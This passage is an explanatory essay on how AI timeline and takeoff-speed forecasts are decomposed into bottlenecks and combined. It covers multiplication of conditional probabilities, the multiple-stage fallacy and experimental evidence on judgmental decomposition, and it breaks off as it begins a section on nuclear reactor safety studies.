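# Decomposing AI timeline forecasts into bottlenecks, and the disagreement over takeoff speed

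## What timelines, takeoff and bottlenecks mean

AI forecasting estimates when artificial intelligence will reach particular levels of ability and how quickly the world will change as it does. People usually call a forecast of the date a *timeline* and the pace of change *takeoff speed*. Some forecasters choose a date by judgement or by extending a single trend line. Others use decomposition, which means splitting the forecast into parts, such as the supply of computer chips or the share of research that AI can do, estimating each part separately and combining the estimates by a stated rule. Decomposition lets forecasters check their estimates of the parts against new evidence as it arrives, without waiting for the predicted date to pass.

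Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Karl, accept the same trend in AI capability and expect much the same systems to exist in 2030. Ana expects takeoff to last one year, while Karl expects it to last decades. Both forecasts can be consistent with the trend. They may be measuring different periods: Ana may count from the first AI that matches human professionals to the first that far outclasses them, while Karl counts from when AI first adds noticeably to world output until it has remade the economy. Or they may mean the same thing by takeoff but disagree about which inputs will run short during it, which a chart of past capability does not show.

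A computer scientist who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do virtually all the cognitive work humans do) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, the researcher Ajeya Cotra writes that she suspects many people who worry little about AI now combine a very short timeline to AGI with a very long one to AI transforming the physical world. Suppose AI could do all the intellectual work of engineers and physical scientists in 2028. On the fast view she describes, vastly superhuman AI follows within months and soon produces technologies that humans would have needed centuries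 to develop. On the slow view, this takes some years. Sceptics expect research to speed up modestly, or just to avoid slowing down.

### Timelines and transformative AI

A timeline is a probability distribution over when AI reaches a stated milestone, rather than a single date. For example, a timeline might give a 10 per cent chance by 2030, 50 per cent by 2040 and 80 per cent by 2070. Milestones that sound alike can produce very different timelines. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues summarise, the median estimate gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047 of machines that outperform humans at every task. For the full automation of labour, the median was 2116.

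One common milestone is transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the economy is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* quotes Cotra's definition of it as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it wherever it was profitable. World output has recently grown by about 3 per cent a year, so the definition implies growth of about 30 per cent, which would double the economy in under three years. Because the definition assumes that people use the software, a system could qualify as transformative even if a ban kept it out of every office and factory.

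### Four measures of takeoff

Takeoff speed is the time between two milestones in the development of advanced AI. The term has no definite meaning unless both milestones are stated, and writers have often left one unspecified. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, on the website of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, started from AI at nearly human level and offered two alternative end points that could be decades apart: AI that far exceeds human capacities in almost all areas, or a world in which AI does almost all economically productive work.

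In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined takeoff as the transition from human-level AI to superintelligent AI. On his scale, as given in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed experts about a similar interval. The median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of reaching human level, and a 75 per cent chance that they would do so within thirty years.

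Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defined takeoff speed by world output instead. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he proposed calling takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling over some four-year interval before it begins its first doubling within a single year. "Slow" is relative, since an economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19 per cent a year, while world output has lately needed about two decades to double.

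*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, measures takeoff from an earlier point, when AI could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, to the point when it could readily automate 100 per cent. Each task is weighted by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably adapt their work to the AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. Davidson chose 20 per cent as a compromise, because AI might reach 5 per cent through a single success such as driving, and at 50 per cent it might already be transforming the economy. His simulation gave a median of about three years for this interval, and he guessed that superintelligence would follow AGI in less than one more year, so his estimate of takeoff speed depends on which interval is measured.

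The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will reach a series of milestones, beginning inside AI companies. The first is the automated coder, reached when a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than its AI for software engineering. The last is superintelligence, AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. An intermediate milestone is AI that dominates top human experts. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports the project's estimate that progressing from the automated coder to this intermediate milestone takes 1.5 years at full speed, with no regulation and with the company dividing its computing power as usual.

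### The same events on each measure

In one hypothetical history, AI can readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks in January 2028. The automated coder arrives in January 2036. Two years later AI can do every cognitive task as well as a human professional, with enough chips to run it everywhere, and in July 2038 a company builds a superintelligent system. Until January 2040, governments permit AI only in minor uses, and world output grows at 3 per cent a year. They then lift the restrictions all at once, and output doubles within twelve months.

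| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result in this history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Human-level AI, January 2038 | Superintelligence, July 2038 | Six months: moderate |
| Christiano | No interval to time: the test is the order of the doublings | First one-year doubling begins in January 2040 | No four-year doubling before it: fast |
| Davidson | 20% of cognitive tasks, January 2028 | 100% of cognitive tasks, January 2038 | Ten years: slower than four in five of his simulated takeoffs |
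| AI Futures Project | Automated coder, January 2036 | Superintelligence, July 2038 | Two and a half years |

In a second version of this scenario, the only change is that governments lift the restrictions gradually. Output doubles between 2040 and 2044, and the first one-year doubling begins in 2045. This makes the takeoff slow on Christiano's test but doesn't change the other three results.

In the full version of his study, the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson distinguishes capability takeoff, how fast AI's abilities improve, from impact takeoff, how fast AI's effects on the world grow. He notes that either can be faster than the other. If rules and safety concerns took many decades to give way, a fast capability takeoff would lead to a slow impact takeoff. If more advanced systems spread with shorter delays than their predecessors, impact would take off faster than capability.

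Output is a useful measure because statisticians already track it and it has a long history to compare with. The *Takeoff speeds report* divides each doubling time of world output by the next, and treats a ratio of four or more as fast and two or less as slow. None of the five doublings since 1913 reached a ratio of two, and the four between 1100 and 1913 had ratios of two to three. Kokotajlo's analysis for the research group AI Impacts places the one plausible precedent for a sharper jump around 9000 BC, at the beginning of agriculture. But dangerous capabilities may exist well before their effects appear in economic statistics.

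Small differences in growth rates can also determine whether a takeoff is labeled slow. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* considers an economy in which AI substitutes perfectly for human workers and AI output triples every year. If human output stays constant, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI and humans produce equal amounts. Over the four years before that, total output grows by a factor of 1.98, just short of the doubling required for a slow takeoff. The economy would pass that test easily if AI output grew 2.5-fold a year, and clearly fail if it grew fourfold. Gradual progress can also be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous at every point but too steep to ski.

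### What counts as a bottleneck

A bottleneck is an input or step that limits output no matter how plentiful the others are. If a bakery's only oven is full, doubling the flour and the bakers will not produce more loaves, but adding a second oven will, until something else runs short.

People often use the word for other obstacles that behave differently:

- A **delay** postpones a result without limiting its rate. If someone posts a parcel every day and each takes three days to arrive, the recipient still gets one a day.
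- With a **diminishing return**, each further unit of effort adds less than the one before, though it still adds something. The tenth hour of revision for an exam helps less than the first.
- A **hard ceiling** is a level that no input can raise. On an exam marked out of 100, nobody scores 101, whatever they do to prepare.

These differences affect takeoff speed. If AI reaches two milestones in the laboratory in 2030 and 2033, and every new system takes five years to come into general use, the effects arrive in 2035 and 2038. The takeoff still lasts three years, so a uniform delay lengthens the timeline without changing takeoff speed. If the delay shrinks from five years to three between the milestones, the effects arrive in 2035 and 2036, and the takeoff lasts only one year. A bottleneck that tightens as AI improves makes the takeoff longer. Karl needs bottlenecks of this kind, or delays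 that grow, to get from a takeoff of one year to one of several decades.

Physical capital is a bottleneck in the economic model in the *Takeoff speeds report*. If buildings, machines and technology stay fixed while cognitive labour from AI rises without limit, world output in the model grows only about fourfold. Building a house, for example, takes materials and equipment that thinking can't replace. Physical capital isn't a hard ceiling, because more machines or better technology would raise output again. The fourfold figure comes from the model's assumptions rather than from observation.

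Bottlenecks may also slow the growth of capability itself. Sarma and colleagues describe a view on which superintelligence could arrive a decade or more after AI fully automates research, because a lack of hardware, data or theoretical insight would slow progress. If Karl held that view, he and Ana could both use Bostrom's measure and he could still expect a much longer takeoff than she does.

### Elasticity

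Economists use elasticity to measure how strongly an input affects an output. It is the percentage change in the output caused by a 1 per cent change in that input. If a laboratory hires 1 per cent more researchers and makes 0.4 per cent more progress as a result, the elasticity is 0.4. If the elasticity stays at 0.4, doubling the number of researchers raises progress by about 32 per cent.

In the bakery with a full oven, the elasticity of output is zero with respect to bakers and one with respect to ovens. Revision that brings diminishing returns typically has an elasticity between zero and one. At a hard ceiling, every elasticity is zero. A delay changes when the effect appears but doesn't change the elasticities.

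A related quantity, the elasticity of substitution (σ), measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is near zero, the inputs are needed in nearly fixed proportions, like bakers and ovens, while inputs with σ above one replace each other readily, like gas and electric ovens. When σ is below one, adding more of the plentiful input eventually stops helping, which is the mathematical definition of a bottleneck. Much of the argument over takeoff is about the value of σ for particular pairs of inputs, especially AI labour and computing power.

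### Training, experiment and inference compute

In AI, *compute* means computing power, including the specialised chips that provide it and the data centres and electricity that run them. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* calls it the main input of a leading AI laboratory. Companies use compute for different purposes, and a shortage affects each use differently.

Training compute goes into producing the final model, and a shortage limits how capable that model can be. Experiment compute goes into testing research ideas, often on smaller models, so a shortage slows the search for better methods even when ideas are plentiful. Inference compute runs finished models and determines how many copies can work at once and for how long.

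Davidson distinguishes tasks that AI can *perform* from tasks that it could *automate* because automating a task also requires enough inference compute. If an AI system could perform half of all cognitive tasks but the world had only enough chips to run one copy, it would replace almost nobody. A laboratory can also move many of its chips between uses, so using more of them to serve customers leaves fewer for its researchers' experiments.

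The disagreement between Ana and Karl breaks down into a series of questions, each depending on the answers to the earlier ones. How fast can the inputs to AI, especially compute, grow? How much of AI research will AI be able to do with those inputs? If AI does most of the research, will progress accelerate, and can the acceleration continue without more human researchers or more chips? How quickly will the resulting systems spread through the economy?

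## How the parts of a forecast are combined

Two people can agree about every part of a forecast and still predict different dates if they combine the parts by different rules. AI forecasters mostly multiply probabilities, add durations, look for the scarcest input, or use a formula in which inputs can partly replace one another.

### Four rules

When an outcome requires several events, its probability is the product of theirs, provided that each probability assumes the earlier events have happened:

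P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

Suppose a student can work in Japan only if she passes a language exam and then an interview. She has a 60 per cent chance of passing the exam, and half of those who pass it also pass the interview, so her overall chance is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 per cent. It would be wrong to multiply by the share of all applicants who would pass the interview, perhaps only a fifth, because those applicants include people who speak no Japanese.

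When each stage must finish before the next begins, their durations add up:

T = d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

If a company needs two years to get permission for a data centre, two more to build it and one to train a model there, the model will be ready in five years. If some stages can overlap, the total is the time taken by the longest chain of stages in which each must finish before the next can start.

Some outputs need their inputs in fixed proportions, and then the scarcest input sets the limit. If one unit of output takes a₁ units of the first input, a₂ of the second and so on, then:

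Y = min(X₁/a₁, X₂/a₂, …, Xₙ/aₙ)

Suppose an experiment takes ten chips and one researcher for a day. A laboratory with 200 chips and 50 researchers can run 20 experiments a day, and hiring 50 more researchers won't change that. Similarly, the result arrives only when the last input is available. If there are enough chips by 2028, enough data by 2029 and enough electricity by 2031, the result arrives in 2031.

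Often one input can partly replace another. Economists describe such cases with a production function, a formula that converts quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. A common one for two inputs is:

Y = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here K might be machines and L workers. The weight a reflects how much machines matter, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. (When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^a × L^(1 − a).) Suppose both inputs have equal weight and one unit of each produces one unit of output. If the number of workers then rises a hundredfold while the machines stay the same, the result depends heavily on σ:

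| σ | Output after a hundredfold rise in workers |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 30 |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 50.5 |

At σ = 0.5, output never reaches 2, however many workers are added. Two forecasters who disagree only about whether σ is 0.5 or 2 therefore predict outputs that differ by a factor of 15.

### Ten steps to transformative AGI

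*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) applies the multiplication rule to transformative AGI, which it defines roughly as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at or below the cost of human labor. This is a stricter milestone than transformative AI as defined earlier, since AI could remake the economy while still leaving many physical jobs to people. The paper divides the path to transformative AGI into ten steps and estimates the chance of each by 2043, assuming the earlier steps succeed.

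| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| People invent a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running AGI costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| People invent cheap, good robots and produce them at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a derailing delay | 90% |
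| Wars do not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The exact product is 0.3996 per cent, so the arithmetic in the paper is correct. The five steps about technology and production bring the chance down to 1.1 per cent, and the five possible derailments cut that by more than half. Using the same method, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance by 2100 at 41 per cent, so their pessimism is mostly about the deadline.

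Modest changes to each of ten probabilities have a large effect on their product. Ten steps at 60 per cent each give 0.6 per cent, ten at 80 per cent give 11 per cent, and ten at 90 per cent give 35 per cent. The paper's figures give the same result as ten steps at 58 per cent each, while ten at 79 per cent would give about 10 per cent. Few people could say with confidence whether the probability of the step about robots, for example, is 58 or 79 per cent.

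Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a low result. They invite readers to substitute their own numbers and predict that readers will struggle to get above 10 per cent.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, argues that it is a mistake to forecast an outcome by listing many stages on the way to it, giving each a probability and multiplying them, because the product is misleadingly small. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy.

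*Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, uses an example from the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at most a 50 per cent chance at each, which implies at most 2 per cent overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six. Silver's figures implied at most a 25 per cent chance of passing the remaining two, while prediction markets gave Trump a 75 per cent chance of winning the nomination.

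A small model shows how this can happen. Suppose a strong candidate has a 90 per cent chance of passing each stage, a weak one has a 40 per cent chance, and observers think there is a 20 per cent chance that this candidate is strong. Before the race, he has a 50 per cent chance of passing any single stage. But his chance of passing all six is 11 per cent, rather than the 1.6 per cent given by multiplying six chances of 50 per cent, because each success is evidence that he is strong. After four successes, his chance of passing the last two is 72 per cent. Silver's low estimate in August may still have been reasonable, as the entry acknowledges. The likely error was to give Trump the same 50 per cent chance at each of the last stages even when assuming he had passed the earlier ones.

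Yudkowsky argues that forecasters who use this method don't revise the probabilities of later stages enough when they imagine the earlier stages succeeding, and that they leave out alternative routes to the outcome. He adds that they avoid very high probabilities, so they can make almost anything look unlikely by listing enough stages. He concludes that nobody should use the method.

**Conditioning on earlier success.** The multiplication rule is a theorem that holds however closely the steps depend on one another, provided each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. If the ten figures in the table ignored the earlier steps, the true chance of all ten succeeding could be anywhere from zero to 16 per cent.

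*Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* uses conditional probabilities throughout, according to its authors' replies in a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. They said their estimate of 46 per cent for chips and power would have been much lower if it had not assumed that the earlier steps succeeded. One commenter found a place where the conditioning looked incomplete. The paper puts the risk of a severe depression at about 0.5 per cent a year, close to the historical rate, although a depression should be much less likely in a world where AI was about to do nearly all work. This makes little difference, because removing the depression step altogether raises the result only from 0.40 to 0.42 per cent.

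The more important question is how much early success in AI would help with the other steps. Sanders suggested that his biggest disagreement with the paper's most detailed critic was over how fast AI would improve itself, and the critic agreed. If AI that passes the first two steps can also do research, it might cut its own running costs and design better robots, so the later probabilities should be much higher. Sanders answered that the first AGI can't help build the chip factories needed for its own training. He allowed that earlier, weaker systems could help, but expected them to speed up work at roughly the pace of past improvements in software tools. Whether his conditional probabilities are too low therefore depends on how much AI speeds up research, and the multiplication rule doesn't determine that.

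**Alternative routes.** The same critic argued that the paper treats things that merely help as if they were requirements. He compared this to five random quantities, each equally likely to fall above or below its average. Their sum has a 50 per cent chance of exceeding its own average, but the chance that all five exceed theirs is only about 3 per cent. Sanders replied that the paper multiplies conditional probabilities. That doesn't answer the objection, because even a perfect estimate of the chance that all five are above average wouldn't give the chance that their sum is.

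For example, suppose that the cost of running an AI system must fall 10,000-fold, and that better chips and better software are each equally likely to cut it 10-fold or 1,000-fold. Three of the four combinations cut the cost at least 10,000-fold, so the chance of success is 75 per cent. A forecaster who instead required at least a 100-fold cut from each would multiply 50 per cent by 50 per cent and get 25 per cent.

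The paper avoids part of this problem because, as the critic acknowledged, its estimate for running costs covers a wide range of possible compute requirements. But the same problem arises between steps. The critic wrote that very capable AI might manage with existing robot bodies, while weak AI would need wildly superhuman ones. Sanders doubted that existing bodies would be good enough even for human-level AI. He pointed out that companies rarely hire people to operate robots remotely, even though plenty would do it for a dollar an hour.

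The five derailment steps can only lower the result. One commenter, however, guessed that there was a 20 per cent chance that an invasion of Taiwan would make transformative AGI by 2043 more likely, and the paper has no step for that possibility. Such omissions matter a great deal when the main route has a chance of only 0.4 per cent, because a separate route with a 3 per cent chance would make the total more than eight times as large.

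Some of the steps are also necessary only for this particular milestone. Another commenter on the forum argued that superhuman AI could threaten humanity even if it were expensive to run, and the contest behind the paper was really about that danger. Leaving out the steps on running costs and robots raises the estimate to 4 per cent, and leaving out the step on chips and power as well raises it to 9 per cent. Of Yudkowsky's three criticisms, the one about alternative routes weakens this estimate the most.

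**Reluctance to give high probabilities.** If ten steps each have a true probability of 95 per cent, the outcome has a 60 per cent chance. A cautious forecaster who gives each step 80 per cent will get 11 per cent. Sanders said that he struggled to justify anything near 100 per cent for the first step, and that the product was small precisely because the components were uncertain. But being unsure about a step doesn't make 60 per cent a safer answer than 95, and multiplying ten cautious answers has led to more than 99 per cent confidence that transformative AGI won't arrive by 2043. It is hard to tell from the paper alone whether its figures have this bias, since some steps may really be that uncertain.

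In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Jeff Kaufman, blogging as jefftk, defended the method after Yudkowsky criticised his use of it. Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, would work. He replied that his probabilities were conditional and that he saw no significant alternative route. He had also wanted cryonics to work, and before he built the model he had decided what probability would persuade him to sign up. He admitted that it is hard to fully imagine a world in which several surprising things have already happened. His first version also had so many "other" categories that they added up to a 75 per cent chance of failure.

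Kaufman's main evidence for decomposition is the conversion funnel, the series of steps by which, for example, visitors to a shop's website become customers. He writes that estimating each step works much better than guessing the overall rate. But a shop can count how many people reach each step, so it can measure the conditional probabilities that an AI forecaster has to guess. The example therefore supports decomposition where such data exist, but is weaker evidence for using it to forecast AGI.

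*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* points out the opposite mistake. When any one of several routes would be enough, and no two can happen together, their probabilities add. Ten such routes with a 1 per cent chance each give 10 per cent. A forecaster who finds 1 per cent uncomfortably low and writes 5 per cent for each will get 50 per cent.

Some commenters asked for the margin of error on the 0.4 per cent estimate, and one suggested, half joking, a range from 0.1 to 50 per cent. The authors replied that a probability already expresses uncertainty and needs no margin of error. That is true only if the probability allows for mistakes in the model. Suppose a forecaster is 90 per cent confident that the ten steps are the right ones, and would give transformative AGI a 20 per cent chance if they were not. The overall estimate should then be 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 20, or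 about 2.4 per cent, most of which comes from the possibility that the model is wrong.

### Bottlenecks that clear together

A forecast that combines several bottlenecks depends on whether they are related. Suppose that AI progress needs more chips, more electricity and more data, and that each shortage has a 50 per cent chance of clearing by 2030. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them clear is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent. If they clear together or not at all, the chance is 50 per cent.

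In most real cases, the shortages are neither independent nor perfectly correlated. Suppose there is an even chance of an investment boom, and each of three shortages has an 80 per cent chance of clearing in a boom and a 20 per cent chance otherwise. Each still has a 50 per cent chance overall, but the chance that all three clear is 26 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent if they were independent. Multiplication gives the same answer if the forecaster updates after each success, using 50 per cent for the first shortage, 68 per cent for the second and 76 per cent for the third. Shortages can also work against each other. If chip factories and power stations compete for the same money, easing one shortage may make the other worse, and the chance that all three clear could fall below 12.5 per cent.

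When any one of the three would be enough, correlation instead lowers the chance of success. The chance that at least one clears is 87.5 per cent if they are independent, but 50 per cent if they either all clear or all fail. A forecaster who lists several ways around a bottleneck should therefore ask whether the same event could block them all.

Correlation between steps matters much less when each step is already likely to succeed. A commenter on the paper by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suspected that its derailment steps counted some of the same risks twice. The reply was that the worst wars, pandemics and recessions of the past century look fairly independent. The commenter still preferred to group the delays together, citing the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War as a causal chain. Even if pandemics and depressions derailed AI only when a war did too, the chance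 of avoiding all three kinds of derailment would rise only from 60 to 70 per cent, and the final estimate from 0.40 to 0.47 per cent.

### Why best-guess durations add up to too little

People usually estimate how long a stage will take by giving its most likely or typical duration. Adding these estimates tends to give too short a total, because a stage can run late by much more than it can finish early. A stage that normally takes two months can't finish more than two months early, but it can easily run six months late.

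Suppose Ana expects takeoff to last about a year and divides it into five stages. Each has a 60 per cent chance of taking two months and a 40 per cent chance of taking eight. Her best guess for each stage is two months, and these guesses add up to ten months, which is within her year. But each stage takes 4.4 months on average, so the average total is 22 months. If the stages are independent, the median total is also 22 months, and the chance that takeoff finishes within a year is only 8 per cent, because a single slow stage pushes the total past twelve months.

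The average total time always equals the sum of the stages' averages, but medians and most likely values generally do not add up this way. If one cause made all five stages fast or all five slow, the average total would still be 22 months, but there would be a 60 per cent chance of finishing in ten months and a 40 per cent chance of taking forty, so Ana's sum would be the right median. Forecasters can handle both cases by simulation. They draw a duration for each stage, including any shared causes of delay, add the durations up and repeat this thousands of times.

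Adding up the stages' durations will also overestimate the total time if those durations are based on today's pace of work and AI from the early stages speeds up the later ones.

A forecast built from durations can also treat early and late arrivals of AGI separately, which a single probability for each step cannot do. Sanders explained that slow learning becomes a bigger obstacle the later AGI arrives. If people invent the algorithms in 2038, AI has only five years to learn nearly every human job by 2043, rather than the fifteen it would have if they were invented in 2028. The 40 per cent for the learning step has to average over all such dates.

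### Conditions for a good decomposition

A forecaster can check most of the following before looking at the final number:

- **One milestone.** Every part refers to the same outcome and the same deadline. A step that matters for replacing nearly all workers may be irrelevant to a forecast of AI that can do research.
- **Steps that are necessary and together sufficient.** Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set this condition for their own list. If the outcome could happen without a step, the forecaster has to estimate that route too and add its probability.
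- **A rule that fits the parts.** Chips and software that can make up for each other belong in one formula, since separate pass-or-fail tests would count a surplus in one as worthless.
- **Probabilities that reflect earlier success.** For each later step, the forecaster should be able to explain what the earlier successes have changed, such as how much money is available or how much research AI can do.
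- **Explicit shared causes.** If an investment boom would ease several shortages at once, the boom should appear in the model.
- **Equal attention to good and bad surprises.** A list of possible delays needs a matching search for events that would speed things up.
- **Parts that people can observe early.** Chip production meets this condition, but a step such as "people invent the right algorithms" may give no clear signal until the end.

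## How decomposition has worked in other forecasts

A forecast can meet all of these conditions and still be less accurate than an unaided guess. Psychologists have tested whether decomposition improves accuracy by asking one group a whole question and another group the same question in parts, then comparing their answers with the truth. Nobody can run such a trial on the future of a technology, but some technology forecasts are old enough to check.

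### Estimating quantities

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, gave 151 Wharton School students up to five questions with known answers. One asked how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. About half of the students estimated the total directly. The others estimated the quantities from which a total was then calculated, such as what percentage of people smoked cigarettes, how many they smoked a day and how many cigarettes there are in a pound of tobacco.

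The researchers measured error by dividing the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller. If the true value is 10, guesses of 2 and 50 both have an error ratio of 5, and a perfect guess has a ratio of 1. Three groups of students provided 13 comparisons between the two methods. Splitting the question reduced the median error in 11 of them, left it unchanged in one and increased it very slightly in the other. It was especially good at preventing very large errors. On the tobacco question, 64 per cent of direct estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20 per cent of estimates built from parts.

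Decomposition helped most with the quantities the students knew least about. When one group estimated the number of families in the United States, the median error ratio was 1.3 whether the estimates were direct or built from parts. The same group estimated how many postcards Philadelphia's high-school students had sent to a radio station to win a free rock concert. The answer was 66.5 million. The median error ratio was 831 for direct estimates and 148 for estimates built from parts, which is much better but still very inaccurate. The original article misprinted the answer as 66.5 billion, and MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) admit in *Judgmental Decomposition* that other papers repeated the figure without anyone questioning it.

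Two of the authors and another professor chose the parts, looking for things people would know about. Forecasters usually have to choose their own. In a small side test, 11 people who devised their own parts for two problems did worse on both than 11 people who were given ready-made ones, although the differences were not statistically significant.

MacGregor and Armstrong suspected that decomposition helps mainly when the answer is a very large number that people have little feel for. They recruited 280 people through a newspaper at the University of Oregon and tested ten questions, six of which had answers of seven digits or more.

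| Question | True answer | Error ratio, asked directly | Error ratio, in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
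| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Decomposition reduced the error on five of the six large quantities and increased it on three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong report a roughly 20-fold improvement in accuracy for the large quantities. But they calculated this by subtracting one error ratio from the other, so when the error ratio for trousers fell from 17.4 to 10.0, they counted it as an improvement of 7.4. Dividing the ratios instead gives a median improvement of about fourfold.

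The three big gains all came on questions where direct guesses were wrong by a factor of more than thirty. The differences for shoes, trousers and *TV Guide* could easily be due to chance. The researchers had also changed their definition of a large number, from more than seven digits to seven or more, after analysing data from earlier studies. Under the original definition, the area of the United States would not have counted as large.

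The question about Argentine immigrants shows how decomposition can fail. The answer was 2,800, but people had to estimate it using the population of the United States, which is in the hundreds of millions, and their median estimate of that population was wrong by a factor of almost two. Their answers to each part varied as much as direct guesses at the total did, and the errors in different parts were related. When several parts are wrong in the same direction, multiplying them compounds the errors. In an example from *Judgmental Decomposition*, two parts that are each 20 per cent too high make the product 44 per cent too high.

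Before using decomposition, MacGregor and Armstrong recommend asking a small sample of people for both direct and decomposed estimates, and using the direct question if its answers vary less. Their own data suggest that this test can mislead. For car accidents, the middle half of direct guesses ran from about 100,000 to 1.5 million, a proportionally narrower range than for the decomposed estimates. But the true figure was 24.1 million. The direct guesses agreed more closely because people were making the same mistake, and decomposition reduced the error more on this question than on any other.

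Splitting a question also made people slightly less overconfident. When people answered directly, they expected 38.9 per cent of their estimates to be within 10 per cent of the truth, and 10.9 per cent were. When they split the question, they expected 32.6 per cent to be that close, and 9.0 per cent were. The gap shrank only because people lowered their expectations, as their accuracy fell slightly. Decomposition can therefore make an absurd estimate reasonable without making it precise.

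In *Divide and conquer*, Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993) asked participants for ranges as well as best guesses for quantities from an almanac. Participants gave values such as the 99th percentile, which they thought the truth had only a 1 per cent chance of exceeding. Some estimated the quantity directly, some estimated parts the researchers had chosen, and some estimated parts they chose themselves. Decomposition made no significant difference to the accuracy of their middle estimates or to how often the truth fell inside their ranges, whether the researchers or the participants chose the parts.

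Decomposition did change the direction of the errors. Direct estimates tended to be too low, with the truth often above the 99th percentile, while decomposed estimates tended to be too high, with the truth often below the 1st percentile. According to MacGregor and Armstrong, the participants had found the parts easier to estimate than the whole, and the researchers had told them the US population. So decomposition can fail even when the parts feel easier to estimate and one of the most troublesome numbers is known.

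### Estimating probabilities

These experiments concern quantities, but many forecasts multiply the probabilities of several events. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reviews the evidence for using this method to forecast whether something will happen. Its examples include Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate for transformative AGI. The post relies mainly on a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who found that very few studies had compared decomposed forecasts with a control group. The successes in their review came from tasks such as separating a series of past figures into a trend, a seasonal pattern and random variation, which is very different from multiplying the chances of ten events.

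A commenter noted that the evidence against decomposition was equally weak, and the author agreed to change the post's title. The author also proposed an experiment in which four forecasters would make 70 forecasts, some by multiplying and some directly, and estimated that it would take them less than six hours.

One method of splitting a probability has done better. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* reports two experiments in which graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions. They judged each probability in the light of a related event, rather than directly, and a calculation combined their answers. For example, suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of rain, and a picnic has a 10 per cent chance of going ahead in the rain and a 90 per cent chance in dry weather. The overall chance of the picnic is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9, or 66 per cent.

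The students' answers were more accurate this way, and more consistent when they repeated the questionnaire. This supports considering one related event at a time and asking what happens with and without it. It gives weaker support to multiplying probabilities along a long chain of steps, because a chain leaves out whatever might happen after a step fails.

### Reactor safety and missing branches

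In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission wanted to know how likely a major accident at a nuclear power plant was. No commercial reactor had had a meltdown, so there was no accident rate to measure. Wellock recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* how Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering, proposed to calculate the chance from the failure rates of individual components. The study, known as WASH-1400, took three years and cost $3 million, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011).

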